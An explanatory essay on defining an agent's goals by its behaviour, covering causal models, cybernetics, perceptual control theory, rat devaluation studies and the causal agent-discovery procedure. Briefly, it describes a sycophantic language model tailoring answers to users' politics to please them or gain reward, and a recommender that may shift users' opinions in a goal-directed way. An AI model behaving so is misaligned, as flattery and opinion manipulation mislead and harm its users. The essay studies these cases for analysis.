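# Defining an agent's goals by its behaviour, and measuring whether those goals stay the same across decisions

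## What it means to define a goal by behaviour

A goal is an outcome that an agent acts to bring about. Under a behavioural account, what an agent does, and what it would do if circumstances changed, determines its goals. Under a mentalistic account, a goal is an inner state, such as a desire or an intention, that causes the behaviour. The behavioural approach has roots in philosophy and in cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. In the early 2020s, AI safety researchers began to restate it in the mathematics of cause and effect so that they could test by experiment whether a system has a goal, and which one.

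In "Agency from a causal perspective", a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes the grass green. They care about how he would respond to a change in the grass. If it needed less water, he would probably use less. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had made the same point with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would do nothing different if the pipe were wider, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

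The 2023 post contains two proposals. The first is that an agent's goal is the set of mechanism interventions it adapts to, which are roughly the changes in how the world works that would lead it to change how it acts. The second is that an agent is coherent to the extent that this goal is similar at different decision nodes, the points at which it makes a choice. Mr Jones's choices are coherent in this sense if he waters, mows and buys fertiliser all for the sake of green grass, but less so if he waters for the grass and mows to annoy a neighbour.

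In the post, MacDermott and colleagues wrote that one can "operationalise" goals and coherence in these ways, but they gave no formula for either. They did not specify which interventions to try, how to get from a list of adaptations to a description of a goal, or how to score the similarity of two goals. In their one example of the first proposal, a sycophantic language model adapts its answers to its user's political leanings, and they suggest that its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. This adaptation is consistent with both goals. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a change that makes pleasing answers get less reward.

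### A causal model of the lawn

A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables directly influence which others, and rules for how they do so. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) build one for the lawn in a companion post, *Causality: A Brief Introduction*. Its simplest version has two variables and one arrow, from the sprinkler to the grass. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass always turns green when the sprinkler is on, and has a 30% chance of turning green when it is off, so the grass is green 51% of the time (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3).

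A passer-by who sees green grass can raise their estimate of the chance that the sprinkler has been on from 30% to about 59%. Someone who paints the grass green learns nothing about the sprinkler from its colour, because the paint has no effect on the sprinkler. Painting the grass is an intervention, a change that someone makes to the system from outside. The arrow from sprinkler to grass means that switching the sprinkler on changes the chance of green grass, but painting the grass does not change whether the sprinkler is on.

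To include Mr Jones in the model, we label some of the variables. The sprinkler becomes a decision node, a variable whose value an agent chooses. Greenness becomes a utility node, a variable that the agent cares about for its own sake. Rain is an ordinary "chance" node, which nobody controls, and Mr Jones can see whether it is raining before he decides. His policy is his rule for choosing actions given what he observes. A good policy is to turn the sprinkler on whenever it is dry, and to do either in the rain, when his choice makes no difference to the lawn.

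The 2023 proposals rely mainly on a variable's mechanism, the rule by which it responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of the grass determines how green it gets from a given amount of water. The mechanism of a decision node is the agent's decision rule there, and since Mr Jones has only one decision in this model, that rule is his whole policy. MacDermott and colleagues draw each mechanism as an extra node and add an arrow from the grass mechanism to the sprinkler policy, to show that the way grass responds to water influences the rule for watering. They call this "backwards causality" because it runs opposite to the effect of water on grass. Nothing travels back in time, since Mr Jones finds out how his grass responds before he decides how to water it.

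*Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions* (Compagno and Zennaro, 2026) raises two objections to this way of putting agents into causal models. The first is that a variable for the agent's intention makes the model circular, because it links an effect back to the action that produces it. The second is that the agent becomes one more mechanism, so nothing distinguishes what it does from what would happen anyway. The version with mechanism nodes largely avoids the first objection, because in the models of Kenton and colleagues arrows between mechanisms may form a loop but arrows between events may not. The second is harder to answer, since Mr Jones's policy does appear as one mechanism among others, and only its sensitivity to the others marks it as his. Compagno and Zennaro prefer to compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had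 not intervened. For example, a person turns on the heater because the room would otherwise be cold. Their method assumes that the agent knows the true causal structure and that background conditions stay fixed while it acts.

### Changes before and after the agent settles its policy

Suppose a contractor replaces the turf with a variety that needs half as much water. If Mr Jones hears of it before he decides how to water this summer, he can choose a new rule. If the contractor does the same work in secret after Mr Jones has decided, the sprinkler runs as before and the lawn gets more water than it needs. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call a change pre-policy if it comes before the agents choose their policies, so they can take it into account, and post-policy if it comes afterwards. For a pre-policy change, one alters the model and then works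 out what the agents will do. For a post-policy change, one works out what the agents will do in the original model and then alters the result.

A mechanism intervention, in the sense the 2023 proposals need, is a change to a mechanism that the agent can learn about before it settles its policy. The agent can be told about the change, which works well with people, or can learn about it through repetition. Kenton and colleagues imagine a mouse that an experimenter puts into the same small maze many times, and that learns only from earlier rounds. The mouse can adapt to a change that lasts through all the rounds, but not to one made in a single round after it has finished learning. For Mr Jones, new turf that stays for several summers is like the lasting change, and a kinked hose on one August afternoon is like the single-round change.

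A policy can produce different actions in different conditions without itself changing. Mr Jones's rule is to run the sprinkler every dry day, so he is still following it when he sees rain and leaves the sprinkler off. He adapts only if the rule itself changes, for instance to watering every other dry day. Someone who watched him for a week and saw the sprinkler go on and off with the weather would learn his policy, but not whether he would change it if the grass were different.

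With more than one agent, some may know of a change while others do not. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) point out that earlier work treated each change as visible to every agent or to none, and they extend the mathematics to cover the cases in between. A longer version of the lawn story shows why this might be useful. Birds come to eat freshly sown seed, but they cannot see it from afar, so they watch for the sprinkler, which Mr Jones uses more often when the grass is new. If he learnt that his new seed needed no watering, but the birds did not know this, he would leave the sprinkler off and they would go on relying on it even though it no longer indicated new seed. Their failure to adapt would not show that they had stopped caring about seed.

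The same caution applies to any experiment on a single agent. If Mr Jones keeps watering as before after the contractor lays new turf, he may not care how much water the grass needs, or he may not have noticed the change. His unchanged habits can be taken as evidence about his goal only if the experimenter has made sure that he knows the turf is new.

### Adapting and compensating

MacDermott and colleagues write that Mr Jones, if his grass needed less water, would adapt his behaviour "to still achieve his goal". That phrase combines adapting and compensating, but each can happen without the other. An agent adapts when it changes its policy in response to a mechanism intervention. It compensates when it acts so that an outcome stays the same, or recovers, despite a disturbance. If new grass needs more water and Mr Jones waters more, he does both, because his policy changes and the lawn stays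 green.

Now suppose that the price of water triples and he decides to let the lawn go brown. He has adapted without preserving anything about the grass. His change of policy shows that he is sensitive to the price of water, but inferring his goal directly from this change would be a mistake. He adapts to more than just the things he wants, including the strength of the pump, which he presumably cares about only as a means to wet grass. For this reason Kenton and colleagues add a formal test that separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. And if Mr Jones came to prefer brown lawns, he would change his policy in order to change the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by treating adaptation to changes in the environment as a sign of robustness, and adaptation to changes in what the agent values as a sign that one can redirect it to new tasks.

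A device can also compensate without adapting. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) studied control systems, which use energy to hold a quantity near a set value. Examples include room thermostats, cruise control in cars, and the processes that keep a mammal's body temperature steady. In one simulation, a random disturbance pushed a quantity up and down, and a controller adjusted its output at a rate proportional to the gap between the quantity and its target. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controller's output mirrored the disturbance almost perfectly, with a correlation of −0.999. The correlation between the controlled quantity and the disturbance was only 0.043, too small to distinguish from zero in runs of this length.

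That pattern of strong opposing action and little change in the outcome is characteristic of compensation, and it distinguishes a controller from things that are merely hard to move. A ball in a bowl also resists a push, but it stays displaced in proportion to the push for as long as the push lasts, whereas Kennaway's controller brings the quantity back to its target. A nail can hold something still, but unlike a controller it doesn't draw on a source of energy. Some writers include compensation in the definition of a goal. *What does it mean to be an agent?*, a paper that draws on work about living systems, defines a goal as a stable end state that a system reaches and maintains by correcting for disturbances.

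A thermostat has a goal by that standard, but by Kenton and colleagues' standard it is not an agent, at least on its own. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a typical AI system that learns by trial and error. Its policy is fixed once training ends, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world. Anyone who applies the behavioural account therefore has to decide what counts as part of the system before asking what its goal is. The boundary between a system and its training is less clear for language models because, as MacDermott and colleagues observe, a user can teach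 them some things in the prompt, without further training.

### Behavioural and mentalistic accounts

Mentalistic accounts explain the same behaviour by the agent's mental states. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as mental representations that combine with knowledge of the world to direct behaviour. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching prevents it. Abel and Ho treat the new routine as evidence of the goal, whereas on a behavioural account, having the goal consists in being disposed to make such changes. Both sides can therefore run the same experiment, such as moving the water in a maze to see whether a rat stops going to the old spot, and disagree only about what the result means. But only a mentalistic account can assign different goals to two systems that would behave alike in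 every circumstance but work differently inside. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intermediate position that one may ascribe mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do.

The simplest reason to define goals without looking inside a system is that very different things seem to have them. MacDermott and colleagues list bacteria, football teams, governments and the characters that language models play. These have no inner part in common that could be the goal, and in a government it is hard to say where one would look. The definition of Kenton and colleagues also does not require anyone to know beforehand which part of a system makes the decisions, or what it is trying to achieve. A behavioural definition is also practical for AI systems. A language model typically has billions of numerical weights, and, as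 Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) note in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, engineers cannot make sense of them by reading them. But engineers can change the model's circumstances and observe what it does. Much of the worry about such systems also concerns how they would act in conditions their designers did not foresee, and a behavioural definition describes goals in terms of how a system would act.

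Studying an agent's behaviour may even reveal something about its internal workings. In later work listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, Jon Richens and Tom Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs a causal model of its world to keep performing well when conditions shift. Behavioural tests can therefore provide evidence about what an agent must know, but this result does not show that the agent also represents its goal internally.

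The behavioural approach can distinguish two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in the experiments performed. Mr Jones may want green grass, or he may want the neighbours to think well of him. As long as the neighbours like green grass, he will adapt to new turf in the same way under either goal. If they came to prefer wildflower meadows, his response would show which of the two goals he has, but not whether he cares about this lawn in particular or any lawn he happens to own. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem with the example of a mouse and a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or keep it for later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of this, because they treat agency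 as relative to the variables in the model. If the sprinkler broke, Mr Jones would have no agency in a model of the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk freely around his garden.

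## Finding goals in people and animals by disturbing what they do

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that could predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of feedback. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) turned this idea into a way of studying any object, living or not, by looking at what reaches it from outside and what it does in return, while ignoring its internal structure.

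### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour as purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a final condition. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move towards any particular final state, whereas a target-seeking torpedo does, because its remaining error governs how it steers. This is negative feedback, in which a system responds to the gap between its present state and the goal by acting to reduce it. Feedback can also work badly, as when a light-seeking machine turns too sharply after its target moves, overshoots, then overshoots further the other way, and finally misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

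The definition leaves open who should do the interpreting, and Rosenblueth and colleagues called it "operationally largely meaningless", though they thought the concept of purpose too useful to give up. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected even to their definition of behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings, by which a stone that lies still while other things move around it is behaving. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. As Tugby (2024) reports in *The property of goal-directedness*, they separated a machine's goal from its maker's, since a weapon may home in on innocent people whatever its designer intended. Later writers kept this distinction.

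Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and the philosopher Ernest Nagel in 1961 tried to say which patterns of behaviour justify saying that a system has a goal. Tugby summarises their answer as two properties, plasticity and persistence. Behaviour is plastic if the system reaches the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. It is persistent if the system compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. Nagel's example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays near 90%. When it rises, the kidneys remove more water, and when it falls, the muscles release more into the blood.

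The psychologist William James had drawn a similar distinction in 1890, in a comparison that Marken retells in *The Study of Living Control Systems*. Iron filings move towards a magnet much as Romeo moves towards Juliet, and one has to put something in the way to tell the two apart. The filings will stop at a card placed in front of the magnet, whereas Romeo will find a way over or round a wall.

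### Marbles, cats and missing streams

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any push, so it is both plastic and persistent, but few people would say that it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, finds a counterexample to each version of this requirement. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes both pendulums, but also the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the blood. Nagel's last version requires the system's own structure to produce the balance between push and correction.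 The marble meets this requirement, because the bowl's structure produces the balance, and a marble in a smashed bowl no longer rolls back to the middle. Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without reference to value.

A simpler answer is to watch what happens while the disturbance lasts. Kennaway used this method to distinguish a controller from a ball in a bowl, and Marken makes the same point about springs and pendulums in a discussion beneath Wilson's *A Quick Review and Analysis of Perceptual Control Theory* (2016).

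Systems that never reach their goals raise a separate problem. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat has not caught a mouse by any route, and its crouching fits equally well with the hypothesis that it is waiting for a bird. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, adds the case of a salmon whose home stream has dried up, so the fish cannot be getting feedback from it.

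The usual reply is to include what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse had appeared, the cat would have chased it. The 2023 definition of a goal, as the set of changes an agent would adapt to, takes the same approach. But Tugby shows that counterexamples are easy to find. If the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, and the cat prefers salmon, it would ignore the mouse it had been waiting for. It would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, even though it wasn't waiting for cream. And a hawk that always wounds its prey but never manages to kill it behaves as though wounding were its goal. Adding "unless something interferes" to the definition makes it trivial if interference means whatever stops the outcome.

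Okasha concludes that it is better to abandon purely behavioural definitions and look for an inner representation of the goal. He also points out that people often drop a goal after a setback, so persistence is a poor guide to human purposes. Others keep persistence as a criterion and add to it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, count giving up coherently as one of the proper ways for goal-directed behaviour to end. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, postpone the search for a definition and propose quantitative measures.

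Tugby's counterexamples are a serious problem for a definition meant to hold in every imaginable case, but an experimenter can test between a few named goals without a general account of what a goal is. To find out whether the cat is waiting for a mouse or a bird, the experimenter could play squeaks from the hole on some days and birdsong from the window on others, with the owner and the salmon out of the room. In the river example, the experimenter could move the salmon to a different part of the river and see whether it still heads for the place where the stream used to be.

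### The test for the controlled variable

William Powers turned this kind of comparison into a method. He and two colleagues published the first major statement of perceptual control theory in 1960. According to the theory, organisms act to keep certain perceptions close to internal reference values, as a thermostat keeps its reading close to its setting. The theory is mentalistic, since the reference value is an inner state, but its procedure for finding out what an organism controls, the test for the controlled variable, relies on behaviour.

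Suppose an experimenter guesses that a driver on a windy road is keeping the car in the centre of the lane. To test this, the experimenter chooses a disturbance that should change the car's position and predicts how far the car would move if nobody were controlling it. For example, a steady crosswind might carry the car 100 cm to the right if the driver did nothing. The experimenter then measures how far the car actually moves. If it moves 100 cm, the guess is wrong. If it moves only 5 cm, something has cancelled the other 95 cm.

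Powers, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Control Theory*, give equations for this. In the simplest case, where the reference value is zero and one unit of steering moves the car by one unit, they reduce to

deviation = disturbance ÷ (1 + *G*)

Here *G* is the loop gain, the amount of correction the system produces for each unit of error. If a disturbance that would move an uncontrolled car 100 cm moves this one only 5 cm, the gain is 19. With no control, the gain is zero and the car moves the full 100 cm. As the gain grows, the deviation approaches zero.

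The formula also shows that a controller with limited gain leaves an error in proportion to the disturbance, as a spring does. The prediction therefore has to include all the ordinary physics, or a stiff spring would pass the test. The experimenter also has to rule out other explanations for a small deviation, such as trees sheltering the road or an automatic lane-keeping system doing the steering. If the driver is in control, the steering wheel should turn against the wind, and the car should drift when fog hides the lane markings.

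The last step is to test a rival variable. On a road of constant width, a driver who keeps to the centre of the lane behaves exactly like one who keeps a fixed distance from the left-hand line. Suppose the lane widens by 60 cm on the right, which moves its centre 30 cm to the right. A driver who controls for the centre, with a gain of 19, will follow it to within 1.5 cm. One who controls for distance from the left-hand line will keep that distance and end up 30 cm from the new centre. The wind could not separate these two goals because it disturbed both variables equally. Neither driver has to change their way of steering, so the test can detect compensation without adaptation.

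Powers and colleagues describe a computer demonstration in which three nearly unrelated disturbances make a ball on the screen drift sideways, change shape and tilt. The participant has a single slider that affects all three variables equally, and secretly chooses one of them to hold constant for a minute. The program identifies the chosen variable from the correlations between the slider and each variable, and they report that it is almost never wrong. The slider correlates best with the two variables the person is not controlling, because its movements largely cancel the disturbance to the chosen variable, as the controller's did in Kennaway's simulation, but affect the other two without being cancelled. With perfect control and three independent disturbances of equal size, the slider's correlation with each uncontrolled variable would be about 0.71.

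### When the obvious purpose is the wrong one

Perceptual control theorists have applied the method to a task in which a target moves up and down on a computer screen and the participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor level with it. The target and cursor are some way apart horizontally, so the participant could be controlling either the vertical distance between them, which is the natural description, or the angle of the imaginary line that joins them. Both are zero when the cursor is level with the target.

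To separate the two, the experimenters varied the horizontal gap, which changes the angle but not the vertical distance. Two people each did ten one-minute trials, one with an easy target and one with a difficult target at each of five gaps from 0 to 980 pixels (about 20 cm). The participants could not cancel a change in the gap, so the experimenters could not look for compensation. Instead, they built two simulated trackers, one that controlled distance and one that controlled angle, fitted each as closely as possible to the human results, and ran them on the same target movements.

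Both people tracked less accurately as the gap grew. The angle model did too, because the same vertical error makes a smaller angle across a wider gap, and the model corrects smaller angles more weakly. A 10-pixel error makes an angle of 5.7 degrees at a gap of 100 pixels, but only 0.6 degrees at 980. The distance model performed about equally well at every gap. Averaged over the two people, the squared correlation between human and simulated performance was 0.99 for the angle model and 0.51 for the distance model.

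The distance hypothesis could still be right if people see vertical distance less clearly across a wide gap. The experimenters therefore gave the distance model a blind zone that widened with the gap, which required four extra fitted parameters. The angle model had been tracking better than the humans, so they added a little random noise to it, which required one. Both models then matched people's overall accuracy equally well, but the angle model matched each person's moment-to-moment cursor movements significantly more closely. The distance model tended to lag at a constant distance from the target, while the people and the angle model wandered around it.

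The experiment gives good evidence that angle is a better description than distance, but it had only two participants and compared only two variables, and a third variable might do better still. It also distinguishes goals more finely than most purposes require. Either hypothesis implies that the participant is trying to keep the cursor level, which may be all someone wants to know. The hypotheses differ in how strongly the person corrects an error of a given size.

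Critics have objected most strongly to how candidate variables are chosen. Wilson, a psychologist of the ecological school, which studies the information that environments offer to perception, accepts that behaviour depends on closed feedback loops. But he argues that perceptual control theory has no account of what information is available in a given task, so it offers little guidance on which variables to test and becomes an exercise in fitting models. He points to Marken's model of people moving both hands rhythmically. People who move their hands in opposite phase tend to slip into symmetrical movement as they speed up. The model does not reproduce this, and Wilson thinks the reason is that it controls the wrong variables. Marken replied that the theory's equations constrain it severely, and challenged Wilson to produce a working model of the same experiment. This reply does not resolve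 the difficulty of choosing candidates, because the test can show that a guess is wrong but someone must first come up with the right one.

### Changing what a lever press is worth

Studying a rat that presses a lever for food requires a different kind of experiment, because the rat isn't holding a quantity steady from moment to moment. It may press the lever because it wants the food, or only because it has pressed it many times before. Starting in the early 1980s, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson, Christopher Adams and Bernard Balleine developed ways to distinguish these explanations.

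In outcome devaluation, a rat first learns to press a lever for a food such as sugar pellets. Later, away from the lever, it eats the pellets and then receives an injection that makes it ill, and this is repeated until it avoids them. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing no longer delivers pellets, so it can't learn directly that pressing now leads to something unpleasant. It has to combine two things it learnt separately, that pressing gives pellets and that the pellets are bad. A control group gets the same pellets and the same illness on different days, so that its pellets keep their value. If the first group presses less than the control group, its pressing depends on the food's current value.

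Contingency degradation stops food from depending on lever presses without changing the food's value. Suppose a press has a 5% chance of producing a pellet, and no pellets come otherwise. The experimenter then adds free pellets, so that there is also a 5% chance of a pellet in any second when the rat does not press. Pressing now makes no difference to how much food arrives. A rat that presses to get food should press less, even though it gets at least as much food as before. It might also press less because it is full or busy eating. To check for this, experimenters can train two actions that earn different foods, then give away only one of the foods. If the rat performs each action to get the food it earns, the action that earned the free food should decline more.

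Both procedures are mechanism interventions in the terms of the 2023 proposals. Devaluation changes how much the rat cares about an outcome, and degradation changes how its action affects that outcome. Both also allow for the caution about unchanged behaviour, because the experimenter can offer the rat the pellets and see whether it refuses them. A rat that refuses the pellets but keeps pressing has learnt about the change but has not adapted its pressing to it.

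Dickinson calls an action goal-directed only if it passes both tests, and he argues that rats meet this standard. Okasha, following several earlier critics, considers the second test too strict, because an animal might act on something like a desire without being able to learn how its actions cause rewards. He prefers to ask whether the behaviour is so flexible and complex that no simpler explanation will do, though he admits that this is vaguer. An example he takes from Barrett (2011) suggests how hard his standard is to apply. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach prey they can no longer see. The detours look planned, but experiments showed that the spiders choose each turn by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

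### Habits

Dickinson calls an action that fails these tests a habit. In an experiment Adams published in 1982, some rats earned 100 sugar pellets by pressing a lever before the pellets were devalued, and others earned 500. After the devaluation, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than their controls, but the rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. Psychologists took this to mean that long practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit, which the sight of the lever triggers whatever the food is worth.

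Such a rat might still look goal-directed to Nagel. It can reach the lever from any corner of the box and get round an obstacle, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to pressing the lever. By that standard its goal would be the press itself, with the pellet as a side effect. Blocking an animal's path can show which outcome it is working towards. An experimenter has to change what the outcome leads to, or what it is worth, to find out whether the animal wants it for the sake of something else.

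The effect of long training has been hard to reproduce. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods have tended to remain sensitive to devaluation even after extended practice. In 2018 a group led by the psychologist Sanne de Wit reported five experiments on people, none of which found that extra practice produced habits. Experimenters therefore cannot assume that an action repeated hundreds of times has become a habit, and have to devalue the outcome to find out.

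## Finding decisions and goals by changing causal mechanisms

An experimenter who devalues a rat's food changes one mechanism and watches one response. *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues, extends this kind of test to a whole system. The experimenter changes each mechanism in turn, records which other mechanisms change in response, and uses the pattern to identify which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions belong to the same agent.

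### A mouse on ice

Their main example is a mouse in a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The causal model has three variables in a chain: the mouse's choice (*D*), its position (*X*), and whether it gets the cheese (*U*).

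A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it arrives on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be there instead. Its chance of cheese is therefore

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

while choosing left gives it a chance of 0.30. Suppose the experimenter now puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that *q* is 0.1. Choosing right then gives a chance of only 0.30, and a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will switch to left. It will also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slides the wrong way. If both things change at once, they cancel out and it goes right as before.

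| *p* | *q* | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that avoids cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | right | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | right | left |
| 0.5 | any | 0.50 | indifferent | indifferent |
| any | 0.5 | 0.50 | indifferent | indifferent |

Smaller changes may not affect the mouse's choice. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.6, choosing right still yields cheese 55% of the time, so the mouse has no reason to switch. It switches only when *p* or *q* crosses one half. An experimenter who tried only small changes could wrongly conclude that the mouse did not care where the cheese was.

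### Which mechanisms respond to which

A mechanised causal model includes a node for each variable's mechanism, as in the model of Mr Jones's lawn. Kenton and colleagues mark these mechanisms with a tilde. In the mouse's world, *X̃* is the slipperiness of the ice (*p*), *Ũ* is the rule for placing the cheese (*q*), and *D̃* is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter can measure this decision rule by letting the mouse learn until its behaviour settles and then watching many more rounds.

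Kenton and colleagues find the arrows using leave-one-out causal discovery. To test for an arrow from *W* to *V*, the experimenter fixes every variable except *V*, then changes *W* alone and checks whether the distribution of *V* changes. There is an arrow if it changes for at least one setting of the other variables. Fixing those variables removes indirect effects. For example, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese, but only through its position. If the experimenter holds the position fixed, the choice makes no difference, so there is no arrow from *D* to *U*.

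The method also works when mechanisms influence each other in a loop, as when two players each adjust their strategy to the other's. However, it can take a lot of work. In a comment on the post in which Kenton and colleagues summarised the paper, Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of ordered pairs of variables grows at about that rate, and the mouse's six variables make 30 pairs. But each pair may need many experiments. Even if every variable had only two values, there would be 16 ways to fix the other four.

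For the mouse, the search finds only two arrows between mechanisms, one from the ice to the decision rule and one from the placing of the cheese to the decision rule. Changing the mouse's decision rule doesn't change how slippery the ice is or where the cheese goes.

### Separating ends from means

These two arrows look alike, although the mouse presumably cares about the ice only because the ice affects its chance of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues distinguish them using structural mechanism interventions, which change a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its direct causes. Setting *p* to 0.5 is an example, because the mouse then ends up on a random side whatever it chooses. Because the intervention changes a mechanism, the mouse can learn of it before choosing its policy.

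An arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ* is terminal if it passes two tests. A terminal arrow means that *V* responds to *W* as an end rather than a means. In the value test, the experimenter cuts the links from *W* to everything it directly affects. The arrow passes if *Ṽ* still responds to changes in *W̃*, which shows that *W* matters for its own sake. In the effect test, the experimenter cuts the links from *V* to everything it directly affects. The arrow passes if *Ṽ* stops responding to *W̃*, which shows that it was responding for the sake of *V*'s effects.

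In symbols, do(…) lists what the experimenter sets, *c* is a cut of the kind just described, and *r* fixes the remaining mechanisms. The value test requires that, for some *w*, *w*′, *c* and *r*,

P(*Ṽ* | do(*W̃* = *w*, *c* cuts off the effects of *W*, *r*)) ≠ P(*Ṽ* | do(*W̃* = *w*′, *c* cuts off the effects of *W*, *r*))

and the effect test requires that, for every *w*, *w*′, *c* and *r*,

P(*Ṽ* | do(*W̃* = *w*, *c* cuts off the effects of *V*, *r*)) = P(*Ṽ* | do(*W̃* = *w*′, *c* cuts off the effects of *V*, *r*)).

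The arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule fails the value test. If the experimenter sets *q* to 0.5, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, so the mouse's position no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the ice is, and stops responding to *p*.

The arrow from the placing of the cheese passes both tests. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so there is nothing to cut in the value test, and the mouse still responds to *q*. For the effect test, the experimenter sets *p* to 0.5, so the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, and the mouse stops responding to *q*. A mouse that still turned towards the side more likely to have the cheese would fail this test. Its behaviour would resemble the habits of the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

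The effect test also excludes mechanisms that respond to others without anyone choosing the response. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for the clicks it gets. The recommender would then seem to have nothing to gain from changing people's opinions. Developers usually fit such models to past data, so if people started to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the rule for predicting clicks. Predicted clicks have no further effects in the causal model that could be cut to stop this response, so it fails the effect test and predicted clicks are not a decision.

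The recommender's policy responds to the rule for predicting clicks, and so responds indirectly to how recommendations change people. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may therefore influence its users in a goal-directed way. The ordinary causal diagram did not show this because it looks the same however the developers obtained the click model. The researchers therefore advise trusting an analysis based on such a diagram only if no mechanisms except decision rules respond to other mechanisms.

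### From arrows to agents

Once the experimenter knows which arrows are terminal, they can label the variables. A variable is a decision node if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility node if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance node. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, either directly or through other decisions and utilities, belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, *D* is a decision, *U* a utility and *X* a chance node, as expected. The procedure finds no agent in a chain of three variables whose mechanisms never respond to one another.

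In a longer example, an AI system makes two decisions, and a person may override either one. The system's rule for each decision responds to the way the person overrides it, so an arrow runs from the overriding to the rule. These arrows are not terminal, because overriding affects the system's choices only through its effect on the final outcome. Terminal arrows run from that outcome to both decision rules, so the procedure assigns both decisions to one agent.

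The same procedure gives the same graph for a mouse that avoids cheese. That mouse goes left when the cheese is mostly on the right, and right when the experimenter moves the cheese mostly to the left, so its rule responds to *q* as much as the cheese-seeking mouse's does. The results of the value and effect tests are also the same. The graph shows that the mouse cares about the cheese, but we need the direction in which it adapts to tell whether it wants the cheese. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that there are effectively only three goals to consider here: getting the cheese, avoiding it, and being indifferent to it. An arrow rules out indifference, and the table of choices above distinguishes the other two.

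In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) find a related difficulty with drawing utilities as variables. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If each agent's utility has its own node, an experimenter cannot change the two independently, because they are linked logically, not causally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore draw the number of bicycles as a single node and treat each agent's utility as a function of it. This separates the variable an agent cares about from the values the agent prefers it to take.

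### When the labels are correct

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the true graph of decisions, utilities and agents if five assumptions hold:

1. Each connected group of decisions and the utilities they affect belongs to exactly one agent, and includes at least one decision and one utility.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy for its goals in every situation, whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
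3. When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same fixed order.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable respond to its direct causes in any way that involves no randomness.

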